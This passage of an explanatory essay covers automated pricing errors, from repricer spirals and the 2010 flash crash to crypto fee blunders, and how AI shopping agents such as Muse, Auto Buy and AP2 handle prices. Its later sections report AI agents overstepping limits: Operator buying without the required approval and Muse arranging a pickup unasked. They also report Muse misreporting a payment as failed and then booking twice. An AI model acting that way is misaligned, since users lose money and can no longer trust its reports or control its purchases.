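Some sellers exploit this on purpose. A ChannelX commenter reported hearing a man on the radio say that he sold about 1,000 products without a repricer and lowered his prices so that his competitors' software would follow. Once they had sold out at a poor margin, he raised his prices again. The story is second-hand, but the method requires only that rivals' software undercut his prices.

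Shoppers still rush to buy at mistaken prices. On Saturday 22 August 2026, they found 24-packs of Jack Daniel's and cola for A$27 instead of about A$130 at Liquorland, an Australian chain owned by the supermarket group Coles. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026), the team behind a price-tracking website spotted the offer and posted it on Reddit, urging people to buy "before it runs out (or they notice)". The post had about 184,000 views by midday. Thousands of shoppers followed, and Coles' website and app crashed for several hours, which must have prevented some sales.

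A month earlier, the Texas supermarket chain H-E-B had a payment fault rather than a pricing one, but customers reacted similarly. IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026) reports that online orders went through without payment and that some people claimed groceries worth thousands of dollars. H-E-B suspended online ordering, and its staff were able to reshelve the goods from cancelled orders because the goods were still in its shops.

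As far as anyone knows, people did most of the buying in these cases, except perhaps at the £10 price that Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C left up for a minute. Software that buys automatically at a target price would make cases like that one more common.

### High prices that people could not refuse

Buyers refuse a high price only if they can do without the thing or get it elsewhere in time. Three days after the penny sale, on 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and people nearby tried to leave. Uber's software raises fares when ride requests outnumber available drivers. That morning it raised them to about four times the normal fare, with a minimum of A$100 according to press reports, and some passengers paid. Uber first defended the fares as a way to bring more drivers into the area, then offered free rides out of the centre and refunded people who had already travelled.

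Uber's software worked as designed, raising fares when many people wanted to leave at once. The app warned passengers of the higher fare and asked them to approve it, so they paid it knowingly, but the approval step didn't give them another way home.

Even so, four times the normal fare is far below the prices a spiral can reach. Urgency raises the most that people will pay, sometimes by a lot, but there is still a limit, and nobody would have paid A$1 million for a taxi ride. Suppose that a factory loses £5,000 for each day a machine stands idle, and the only spare part available for delivery tomorrow costs £2,000 instead of the usual £50. The manager should buy it, even if he suspects that two repricers produced the price. A spiral in spare parts could therefore cost buyers money at prices that would have been harmless for a textbook.

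Refunds were also easier in Sydney than they would be after most spirals, because one company had set all the fares, knew who had paid them and was facing public anger. A buyer who overpays an independent seller for an urgent part may struggle even to show that the price was a mistake.

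## What happened when programs traded at absurd prices on the stock market?

On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash, thousands of trades on the American stock market went through at absurd prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than three-quarters of the trades that exchanges later cancelled took place within ten minutes. Apparently no one on either side of the trades considered the price, whereas the shoppers who bought mattresses for a penny in 2014 knew the price was wrong, and the passengers in Sydney knew their fares were high.

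### Market orders and stub quotes

On a stock exchange, buyers post bids, the prices at which they are willing to buy, and sellers post offers. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell immediately at the best available price, with no price limit. This is normally safe for a large company's shares, because many firms compete to trade them and the best bid is very close to the last sale price.

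Suppose a stock has bids for 100 shares at $30.00 and 200 at $29.90, and the only other bid is for 1,000 at one cent. A market order to sell 500 shares fills the first two bids and then sells the last 200 shares for a cent each. If the seller had set a limit of $29, the order would have sold 300 shares and left the other 200 unsold.

The one-cent bid in this example is a stub quote. Market makers, firms that commit to buying and selling particular shares, had to display both a bid and an offer. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, stub quotes technically met this requirement at prices where nobody intended to trade. A firm that wanted to stay out of the market could offer to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. Stub quotes, like bordeebook's $23.7 million listing, do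 no harm until an order reaches them.

Some market orders come from instructions that investors left earlier. An investor with a $40 share may leave a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to $35. Unless the investor adds a limit, this becomes a market order once the price reaches $35, and the share sells at whatever bid is available, even if the investor expected to get $35. Each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers another investor's order. The CFTC and SEC suspected this kind of chain reaction but were still investigating it.

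### How shares came to sell for a penny

Worries about European government debt had been pushing prices down all day. According to the regulators' final report, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the crash began at 2:32 pm, when a mutual fund started to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund's program kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, in which people placed some of the orders, had taken the fund five hours.

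High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Bids for these futures fell from $6 billion in the morning to $58 million.

This was a feedback loop between programs, but not a repricing spiral, because the fund's program responded to trading volume rather than a rival's price. The program did not account for what buyers were paying, just as the booksellers' programs had not accounted for the lack of sales.

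How much the fund was to blame is debatable. In *Testimony of Eric Noll* (2010), Noll, an executive vice president of the exchange company Nasdaq, told the Senate that his firm had found no single "smoking gun". He blamed a combination of nervous selling and communication problems between exchanges. On either account, falling prices alone could not have produced a sale at one cent. The ordinary bids also had to disappear, and someone's order had to execute at whatever bid was left.

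The ordinary bids disappeared because many traders became cautious. According to FOW, some firms' programs shut down automatically when prices moved too sharply, and their staff had to decide whether to continue. They wondered whether the price data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms lowered their bids, and others stopped bidding. Meanwhile, brokers that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent those orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the remaining bids. For some shares, the best prices left were stub quotes.

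Each firm that refused to bid on 6 May was being reasonably cautious, but it made matters worse for people who had already committed to sell. Their next market order went to a lower bid. Nobody else had suffered in this way when a reader refused to buy the fly textbook.

At 2:47:47 pm, for example, the best bid for shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, was about $30. Seven seconds later it was one cent. Within a single second, some Accenture shares sold for a cent and others for more than $30. The bids returned after about seven more seconds. Nothing that happened to the company could explain why its shares lost nearly all their value and fully recovered in that time.

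The high share of short sales is further evidence that nobody was checking prices. The exchanges later cancelled 7,416 trades at five cents or less. Short sales made up about 70% of the trades at such prices between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% over the next five minutes. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. No sensible trader would knowingly sell short at a cent, because they can gain at most a cent per share and may have to pay $30 to replace each one.

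Market orders may not have been the only cause. Noll said that Nasdaq received few of them that day and limited how far any one of them could move a price. Yet Nasdaq accounted for 12,306 of the cancelled trades, more than any other exchange. Many of the orders behind those trades presumably had limits too low to help, since a limit of one cent on a $30 share protects the seller no better than a market order.

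### How much of the market was affected?

About two billion shares, worth $56 billion, changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 pm. More than 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 price.

The CFTC and SEC counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of which were exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like a single share. The trades involved 5.6 million shares, worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Most of the cancelled trades were at prices that were too low, but 2,403 were at more than 160% of the 2:40 price. Those are the closest parallel to someone buying the fly textbook, because the buyer's order accepted a price that was far too high.

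### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 pm an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the S&P 500 futures for five seconds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where these futures trade, had designed it to halt trading when the next sales would trigger a run of stop-loss orders and push the price outside a fixed range. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared and the price began to rise. It kept rising even though the fund's program continued selling until 2:51.

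The five-second pause gave traders' programs time to send new bids, though it was too short for people to confer. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without it. The CFTC and SEC noted that the same rule had taken effect several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

The pause did not protect individual shares. Accenture's bid fell to a cent almost two and a half minutes later, and the exchanges eventually cancelled 11,446 trades from the five minutes that began at 2:45. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own rule that slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply, and it had no trades to cancel. But the same shares could still trade on other exchanges. Nasdaq cancelled trades in 42 shares listed on the NYSE's main market, even though the NYSE had slowed trading in all of them.

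Some observers thought that these slowdowns had made the crash worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer bids, while others thought the slowdowns had attracted buyers. The slowdowns can't directly account for most of the absurd trades, since nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade on the NYSE. The futures pause had an advantage over the NYSE's rule because almost all trading in those contracts took place on one exchange, so sellers had nowhere else to send their orders.

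### Choosing which trades to cancel

People were monitoring the market, but they reacted too slowly. Nasdaq's surveillance system began issuing alerts at 2:23 pm. Its staff contacted NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange where many of the affected funds traded, at 2:48. By then, Accenture shares had already sold for a cent. When the exchanges held their first joint call at 3:16, the worst was over and they could only decide which trades to undo.

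At about 4 pm they agreed to review trades made between 2:40 and 3:00, after considering a 2:30 start. They then argued about how far a price had to be from the 2:40 price to count as an error, and settled on 60%. Nasdaq announced the decision at 6:03 pm, with no right of appeal (NASDAQ OMX, 2010), and its staff worked until after midnight applying the rule.

For isolated errors, exchanges usually chose a threshold of 10% to 20%. Noll pointed out that one side of a trade will usually want to keep it. He also argued that letting mistaken trades near the market price stand gives firms a reason to prevent mistakes. That argument makes sense for a firm with a faulty program, but it is less persuasive for a small investor whose stop-loss order worked as the broker had promised.

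The threshold also treated people with almost the same loss differently. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15.90 got it back, while someone who sold it for $16.10 was left with a $23.90 loss.

Many sales fell short of that threshold, so the exchanges let them stand. The CFTC and SEC counted about 6.6 million shares in exchange-traded funds that sold at between 10% and 60% below their 2:40 prices. The sellers received about $219 million, at least $46 million less than the shares would have been worth at 2:40 prices. As with books priced at double their value, moderately wrong prices did the lasting damage, while the exchanges reversed sales at ridiculous ones. Participants complained that the exchanges had chosen the threshold without a transparent process. American regulators have since tightened the rules on cancellations, trading halts and stub quotes.

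### The textbook and the shares compared

| | Textbook, 2011 | Accenture shares, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd price | $23,698,655.93 for a book priced at $134.97 the next day | $0.01 for a share worth at least $30 |
| Origin of the price | Two pricing rules multiplied each other | Ordinary bids disappeared and left a stub quote |
| Time to leave the plausible range | Weeks | Seconds |
| Nearby reference price | Used copies from $35.54 | Trades above $30 in the same second |
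| Who or what could accept | A person looking at the page | An order with no useful price limit |
| Outcome | No sale | Sales that the exchanges cancelled |

The textbook's price was about 175,000 times what bordeebook asked the next day, while an Accenture share sold for a cent was about 3,000 times too cheap. So the size of the mistake can't explain why the shares sold and the textbook didn't.

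A lack of reference prices can't explain these trades either. Both absurd prices appeared alongside reasonable ones, but this could help only a buyer or seller who compared them. An order that accepted any price went through regardless of the other prices.

Speed also mattered, mainly because Accenture's price fell too quickly for people to correct it. A person would have refused to pay $23.7 million for the textbook even if its price had risen that high in seven seconds. But if Accenture's price had taken six weeks to fall to a cent, shareholders would have had time to withdraw their orders, and other investors would have bought the shares long before the price got that low.

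### Paying $23 million to move $100,000

Software has also paid far too much outside the stock market. The sender of a payment on a blockchain, a shared record of payments, attaches a fee for the miner who adds the payment to the record. On 27 September 2021, a customer of the cryptocurrency exchange DeversiFi deposited 100,000 USDT, a digital currency that tracks the dollar. The fee was 7,676 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth about $23 million.

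A software fault caused DeversiFi's $24 million error, although headlines such as Bloomberg News' *Crypto Exchange Says $24 Million ‘Fat-Finger’ Trade Being Undone* (2021) used the traders' term for a typing mistake. According to DeversiFi's post-mortem, its program sometimes calculated a fee that was not a whole number. A software library that could handle only whole numbers then converted the fee into a much larger number, about a million times too large in the company's example.

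A person probably approved this payment. The customer used a Ledger, a small device that displays the maximum fee and requires its owner to confirm it. When DeversiFi's staff reproduced the fault, the device showed the fee as a code of letters and digits beginning with B526. DeversiFi wondered whether the customer had seen something similar. If so, the customer had a final chance to approve the fee, but the device did not show the amount in a form most people could read.

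The payment also had a maximum fee, but the customer didn't choose it. The program that calculated the fee also supplied the maximum, so one fault could make both far too high. The minimum prices at RepricerExpress had failed for a similar reason.

Most customers who encountered the fault didn't have enough money to cover the fee, so their payments failed and usually worked when they tried again. The customer who paid the fee had $23 million available. DeversiFi had noticed occasional failures but found it hard to tell them apart from ordinary network problems.

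The miner had collected the fee automatically, without noticing. DeversiFi saw that the miner regularly sent money to an account at Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, and Binance passed on a message. The miner replied that evening, returned 7,626 ether and, at DeversiFi's suggestion, kept the other 50, worth about $150,000. As CoinDesk (2021) observed, the miner could have kept everything, and a court probably could not have forced a refund.

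Paxos, which provides cryptocurrency services to other firms, made a similar mistake on 10 September 2023. It paid a fee of about 19.8 bitcoin, or roughly $500,000, on a transfer that The Block (2023) valued at $200 and CoinDesk (2023) at $2,000. Fees are typically no more than $20, so Paxos paid at least 25,000 times the usual amount. It blamed a bug in its own operations.

The mining entrepreneur Chun Wang drew attention to the payment and put the money on hold. Unchained (2023) quotes him saying he would share it among miners if nobody claimed it within three days. F2Pool, the group of miners that had received the fee, checked Paxos's identity and refunded the full amount on 15 September.

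Both companies recovered nearly all their money because they could reach the recipient, and the recipient chose to return it. These two famous refunds are weak evidence of what usually happens, because a miner who receives half a million dollars in public may worry about his reputation. Someone who overpays by $500 may never contact the miner.

### How far shares resemble shop goods

The exchanges could undo the trades of 6 May partly because shares are interchangeable. A seller who gets back an Accenture share has lost nothing, even if it is not the one he sold. A shop would find it harder to take back a customer's mattress, and might be unable to sell it as new.

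Shares also trade in large volumes, which makes mistakes easier to spot and quicker to correct. The exchanges had a recent sale price for each security and could compare every later trade with it. Accenture's price recovered within seconds because many investors were ready to buy at close to $30. An out-of-print textbook may go months without a sale, so there may be no recent price for comparison and no competing buyer to correct a mistake.

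Central clearing gave the exchanges more time. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and handles the exchange of shares and money, which in 2010 took place three days after the trade. The exchanges could therefore cancel sales that evening, before delivery, under rules that all their members had accepted. Online shops have no such common system. Amazon can cancel an order on its own site before the goods ship, but it can't cancel purchases from other shops. Ether and bitcoin are as interchangeable as shares, but no exchange had the authority to order a refund of the blockchain payments.

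Shop goods usually have a protection that the shares lacked, because most shoppers see the price before they pay. Software that buys for them could remove this protection by accepting any price, as a market order does, but not if it must stay below a sensible price ceiling or show a person the total before paying.

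## How do AI shopping agents buy in 2026, and when does a person see the price?

An AI shopping agent searches for goods and can buy them for a person or firm. The most popular one in late 2026 still shows its user the total before it pays, but some agents are supervised less closely. Amazon's Auto Buy places an order automatically once the price falls to a level the user chose, perhaps months earlier. A published standard for agent payments goes further by letting software complete purchases within whatever limits the user has signed, which need not include a price limit.

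| Permission | Example | When a person sees the price | What can stop an excessive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final approval | Meta's Muse | Just before payment | The user, by reading the total |
| Price ceiling for one product | Amazon's Auto Buy | When making the request, then after the order | The target price |
| Wider standing authorisation | Autonomous mode of the Agent Payments Protocol | Perhaps only after payment | Any price limit the user has signed |

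### Muse and the total in the chat

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Britain that November. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it can open a browser, fill in forms and keep working after the user closes the app. It requests the user's approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. A user can ask for a birthday present in the morning and not open the app again until Muse has an order ready to approve.

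Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, users approve the total of every purchase in the chat. More than a million businesses accept Link directly. For purchases elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. That restriction presumably covers the amount, so the payment would fail if the price rose after the user approved it. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that British users must also approve each purchase separately, even if they have connected the shop and saved a payment method.

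A total in a chat message is harder to overlook than a delivery charge at the bottom of an order form. Barbara Carroll, who paid $7,455 for delivery of toilet paper, would have seen that charge in a single alarming total. But someone buying through an agent sees only the comparisons the agent includes, whereas a shopper on the fly textbook's Amazon page in 2011 saw used copies from $35.54 beside the new ones. Nobody would approve $23.7 million, but $90 for an unfamiliar textbook looks reasonable until you learn about the $35.54 copy. GeekRadar makes a similar point about shoes, since the correct price for the wrong size also looks plausible.

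People may also stop reading the requests. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate program, Sentinel, that decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it. Meta's executives told Axios that people can start approving constant requests by reflex, so Muse can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised before. Techlicious cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of the actions it asked about.

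That figure is weak evidence about shopping. If one order in a thousand had a wrong price, a shopper who caught every error would still approve 99.9% of orders. Coding tools also ask for approval far more often than shopping agents do, and their requests rarely mention money. Still, some Amazon shoppers overlooked absurd delivery charges without being worn down by repeated requests, and a Muse user could do the same.

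Several other services still require a person to approve or complete the purchase. The shopper approves each order that Amazon's "Buy for Me" places on other companies' websites. Amazon's Scheduled Actions can choose detergent or pet food every month, but it only notifies the customer or fills the cart, and the customer checks out.

### Auto Buy and the price chosen in advance

Auto Buy users give their agreement at the start. They tell Amazon's shopping assistant to buy a particular product when it reaches a target price. The assistant was called Rufus until it became Alexa for Shopping on 13 May 2026, according to Amazon (2026). Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, written when Amazon introduced the feature ahead of the 2025 Black Friday sales, explains that the user confirms the price and ticks a box labelled "Auto Buy". After that, the software can place the order without asking again.

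In its current description, updated on 29 October 2026, Amazon confirms that the assistant will "regularly check prices" and complete the purchase with the customer's default payment method. It gives no interval, quantity limit or cancellation period. Those details come from other accounts, some of them about a year old, so Amazon may have changed them:

- The software checks prices every 30 minutes, according to Modern Retail, which took the figure from Amazon's announcement.
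- The customer has 24 hours to cancel before the order ships. Modern Retail found this in the fine print when it tested the feature.
- A request stays active for up to six months, and the customer gets a notification once the software has placed the order, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*.
- Each customer can have one request per product, for one unit, and up to 200 requests altogether. These limits come from a post on the bargain forum Slickdeals, which adds that Auto Buy works only for Prime members and for goods that Amazon ships from its own warehouses.

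According to ConsumerAffairs, the user sees the current price and the lowest price of the past 30 days before choosing a target price. That is a better reference than most shoppers had in the earlier cases. It may be nearly six months old by the time the software buys, but that does little harm because the target price is a fixed ceiling. A customer who agreed to pay $25 for dumbbells will pay $25 or less, whatever two repricers have done to the price in between. A more likely disappointment, which Modern Retail raises, is receiving garden tools that the customer wanted in spring and has since forgotten.

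Requests for a percentage discount are less clear. Amazon suggests the instruction "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off". If the headphones cost $200 and the software turns the request into a target of $140, the user would pay no more than $140. If the software instead recalculates the discount from a list price that the seller can change, the seller could raise the list price to $400 and trigger the order at $280. Modern Retail reports that the user confirms the pricing details first, which suggests a fixed target.

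The price ceiling protects the buyer, so the risk lies with sellers whose prices fall by mistake. The one-unit limit would prevent a case like the one in 2014, when a single customer bought 95 of Martin Le Corre's board games. But the limit applies to each customer, so a shop with 50 headphones in stock could still face requests from 500 customers. If Slickdeals is right about the warehouses, Auto Buy also covers the goods that sellers found hardest to hold back during the penny sale. The 24-hour cancellation period is for the buyer, who has little reason to give up a bargain.

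A very brief pricing mistake might trigger few requests. If the software checks each request every 30 minutes, with checks spread evenly over the half hour, a £10 price that lasts one minute would trigger about one request in 30. A mistake that lasted as long as the RepricerExpress failure would trigger all of them.

### Signing limits and leaving

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of published rules that shops, payment companies and makers of AI agents can build into their systems. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the finished order and approves it, much as with Muse. In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance, and the agent later completes an order within them while the user is away.

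The user gives this permission in two digitally signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate concerns the goods and the Payment Mandate concerns the money. Both begin as "open" mandates, which contain limits but no particular order. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains what follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, including the proposed limits.
2. A separate screen shows them to the user, confirms the user's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs the mandates once the user agrees.
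3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed order with the final price.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its own digital key.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the payment with the signed limits. If it fits, the company issues a token that the shop can use to collect the money.
6. The shop checks the order against the limits on the Checkout Mandate and starts the payment.

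No person has to see the final price after the user leaves in step 3. The shop or the payment company may send the order back for the user's approval, which makes the purchase direct, but neither has to if the order meets the limits.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, two of them on the size of payments. An amount range covers a single payment and must state a maximum. A budget caps the total of repeated payments. The document doesn't require a mandate to include either. The other six restrict, for example, which shops the agent may pay, with which card and on what dates. According to the payments company Eco, the user can also restrict the merchants and items on the checkout side.

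A company building an AP2 service could require a maximum price, and a sensible company would. But if neither the service nor the user sets one, the agent may pay whatever an approved shop charges for an approved item, which is close to a market order. The main specification also recommends, but does not require, that the agent's permission expire as soon as the task allows.

In AP2's example, the user signs a maximum of $200, valid for one hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199, which passes because it is below the maximum. None of the required checks compares $199 with what the goods normally cost, so they protect the user only from prices above the maximum the user approved.

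### Who enforces the ceiling?

AP2 has an advantage over the minimum prices at RepricerExpress, which failed along with the program that held them. Under AP2, a payment company checks the price ceiling even if the agent has misread the price. The specification requires conventional code for this check, so a misleading product page might fool the language model that does the shopping, but it can't get a $2,000 charge past a $200 ceiling.

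The agent drafts the limits that the payment company enforces, and it can get them wrong. If the user asks for something under $200 and the agent writes $2,000, the payment company will enforce $2,000. Only the user can catch the mistake, by checking the limit on the screen before agreeing to it.

AP2's documentation has a small inconsistency about units. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, so 20000 means $200, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A payment program that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to $20,000. Version 0.2 is an early version and testing should expose such a mistake, but DeversiFi's $23 million fee also began when one program misread a number from another.

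Shops might want to know an agent's spending limit, since a seller who knew that the agent could pay $200 would have little reason to ask $150. AP2 makes the limit harder to discover by sending the Payment Mandate to the payment companies and only the Checkout Mandate to the shop. Under AP2, agents should also reveal no more of the user's limits than each check needs. However, one company may play several roles, so a large retailer that processes its own payments could see both mandates.

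### Repeated purchases by businesses and machines

Final approval is probably rarest when software buys the same things repeatedly. AP2 lets an agent reuse one mandate daily, monthly or on demand, with an optional limit on the number of purchases. Suppose a firm authorises one printer cartridge a month and a total budget of $1,000. At the usual $50 each, a year's cartridges cost $600. If two repricers have pushed the price to $900 by the first purchase, the payment still fits the budget. A $75 limit on each payment would stop it.

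Businesses automated their ordering long before AI agents, as the bookseller's worry about careless librarians shows. Often the buyer and supplier have agreed on a price in a contract, so a spiral on a public marketplace can't affect it. The danger is greater when the software is allowed to buy from any seller on an open marketplace, especially when a part is urgent and only one or two sellers offer it.

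Having a person approve each purchase makes even less sense when one program pays another a tenth of a cent for a piece of data, because the person's time would cost more than the data. One mistaken payment hardly matters, but a program might make 10,000 payments in an afternoon. Together they would cost $10 at a tenth of a cent each, and $10,000 if the price rose to a dollar. No single payment would look alarming, so a total budget is more useful here than it was for the printer cartridges.

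### Popular, but not everywhere welcome

CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026) reports that by 22 September, two weeks after its launch, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of 3.4 million downloads by the end of September. These figures count installs, and many users may never have bought anything with Muse, which also writes emails, plans parties and adjusts training schedules.

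Use of Auto Buy is harder to judge. Amazon told investors in 2025 that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year, but that figure includes everyone who asked it a question. Will Haire, who runs a marketing agency for online merchants, told Modern Retail that Auto Buy felt "a bit like handing the casino your credit card". Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, doubted that many people would discover it, because it had no button on the product page at launch.

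A Vogue Business survey cited by Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* found similar reluctance. Thirty-one percent of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, and 72% would not share their card details.

The survey asked about fashion and beauty, which people may enjoy choosing more than they enjoy choosing detergent. We can also learn little about Muse from the answer about card details, because Muse never sees the card number. People's survey answers can also differ from what they install, and Muse reached the top of the App Store within days of Sataua's article. Its promise to ask before each purchase may have helped it get there.

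Some businesses don't want agents as customers. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, published on 20 September, Bishop (2026) reported that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its site from Muse and then blocked the agent. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Le Recul reports that a researcher took control of Muse remotely, so the security concern has some basis. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, because it sells through its own assistant. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

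Other companies are cooperating. Meta named Marks & Spencer, Trainline, easyJet and the electronics chain Currys among Muse's partners in Britain. But for now, Amazon blocks the most popular outside agent from its marketplace, where the price of the fly textbook spiralled. The main software that buys there without a person's final approval is Amazon's own, and it has a price ceiling.

### When the permission failed

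The known mistakes by consumer agents involve small sums. In early 2025 Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, much of which went on delivery and fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before completing a purchase, but it bought the eggs without asking. A rule requiring final approval doesn't protect users if the agent can pay without it. Link now issues a virtual card only after the user approves a total, which would have blocked this order.

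A journalist had a different problem with Muse in September 2026, described in The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary, the journalist was trying to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse said the payment had failed and the card hadn't been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist sent a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, saving the journalist $408 plus taxes and fees.

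It isn't clear whether the journalist approved the second booking. If they did, the total would have looked right, because each booking had an ordinary price and the mistake was paying twice. To prevent this kind of error, AP2 bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, so an error message on a web page would not be enough.

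Permission can also cover more than the user expected. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had allowed Muse to answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which retells a Guardian report, says Muse arranged for a buyer to collect the keyboard in late September without Robb's knowledge. He had expected the agent to ask again before anyone visited. The buyer waited outside Robb's building for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Robb was selling, but an agent with broad permission to buy could surprise its owner in the same way.

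None of these cases involved a price produced by a repricing spiral, and there seems to be no public record of an AI shopping agent paying one. The hotel and the eggs had ordinary prices, apart from the fees. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because Muse is three months old and nobody has published a count of purchases made without final approval. A moderately inflated price would also be hard to recognise afterwards, though AP2's signed records would preserve the exact price and the limits the user agreed to.

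## Do AI buyers refuse an absurd price?

The best current models would probably refuse to pay $23.7 million for a textbook, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The inflated prices in experiments on AI buyers have mostly been less than double the fair price. In some of these experiments, agents noted a reason not to buy and then bought anyway.

An agent that can pay without final approval and has no price ceiling must recognise an absurd price, decline to pay it even though the user asked it to buy, and do both every time to protect its user. The repricers of 2011 could not recognise an absurd price because they had no information about what books cost. A language model has plenty of that information and can almost certainly tell $30 from $23.7 million. It is less certain to decline the purchase, or to do so reliably.

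### Choosing among eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues tested AI agents in a simulated shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, and the agent had to choose one to buy. The researchers shuffled the products between pages and multiplied each usual price by a random factor, which lay between 0.56 and 1.8 about 95% of the time. They also varied the ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". After nearly 4,000 pages per model, they could estimate how much the price alone affected the agent's choice.

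The main tests, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all three preferred cheaper products. A 1% price rise cut a product's sales by about 1.6% with Claude or GPT-4.1 and by 2.2% with Gemini, which is roughly how strongly people respond to the price of a single brand. At these rates, doubling the price of a product that the agent chose 10% of the time would cut its share of choices to about 3.5% with Claude or GPT-4.1 and 2.4% with Gemini.

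A seller who charged double would therefore still make some sales, and a good position on the page could win back the rest. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini, the same move offset only a 17% increase. Telling the agents to ignore position barely changed this. Telling them to put price first as well made them three to six times as sensitive to price.

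In simple tests where eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, older models often failed to choose the cheaper one.

| Model | Missed a 1% discount | Missed a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% |
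| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The models were better at keeping to a budget. When the user set a limit, such as $25 for a fitness watch, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 exceeded it, in 4% of trials.

Some agents that passed over the cheaper listing explained that its price might be a display or pricing error. So these models can already flag possible pricing mistakes, but here they flagged an ordinary small discount. Telling a mistaken price from a correct one takes some work. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to find excessively high prices by comparing each product with similar ones. It warns that similar-looking products may differ in pack size, brand or function. A box of 24 may reasonably cost 20 times as much as a single item, so a price that looks ten times too high is sometimes right. But pack size could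 not explain why a new textbook costs over 600,000 times as much as a used copy.

When the researchers repeated the main ACES tests in late September 2025, Claude and GPT-4.1 behaved much as before, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row more strongly. Replacing a preview of that Gemini model with the finished version had already changed which office lamp and which toilet paper sold best. A later version of the study covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Besbes and colleagues report that models still prefer cheaper products and differ in which positions they favour. Agents have also improved at the simple tests.

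ACES can't show whether an agent would refuse a price, because the agent had to buy something. If it had seen only the two new copies of the fly textbook listed on 18 April 2011, it would have passed the test by buying the cheaper one for about $18.65 million.

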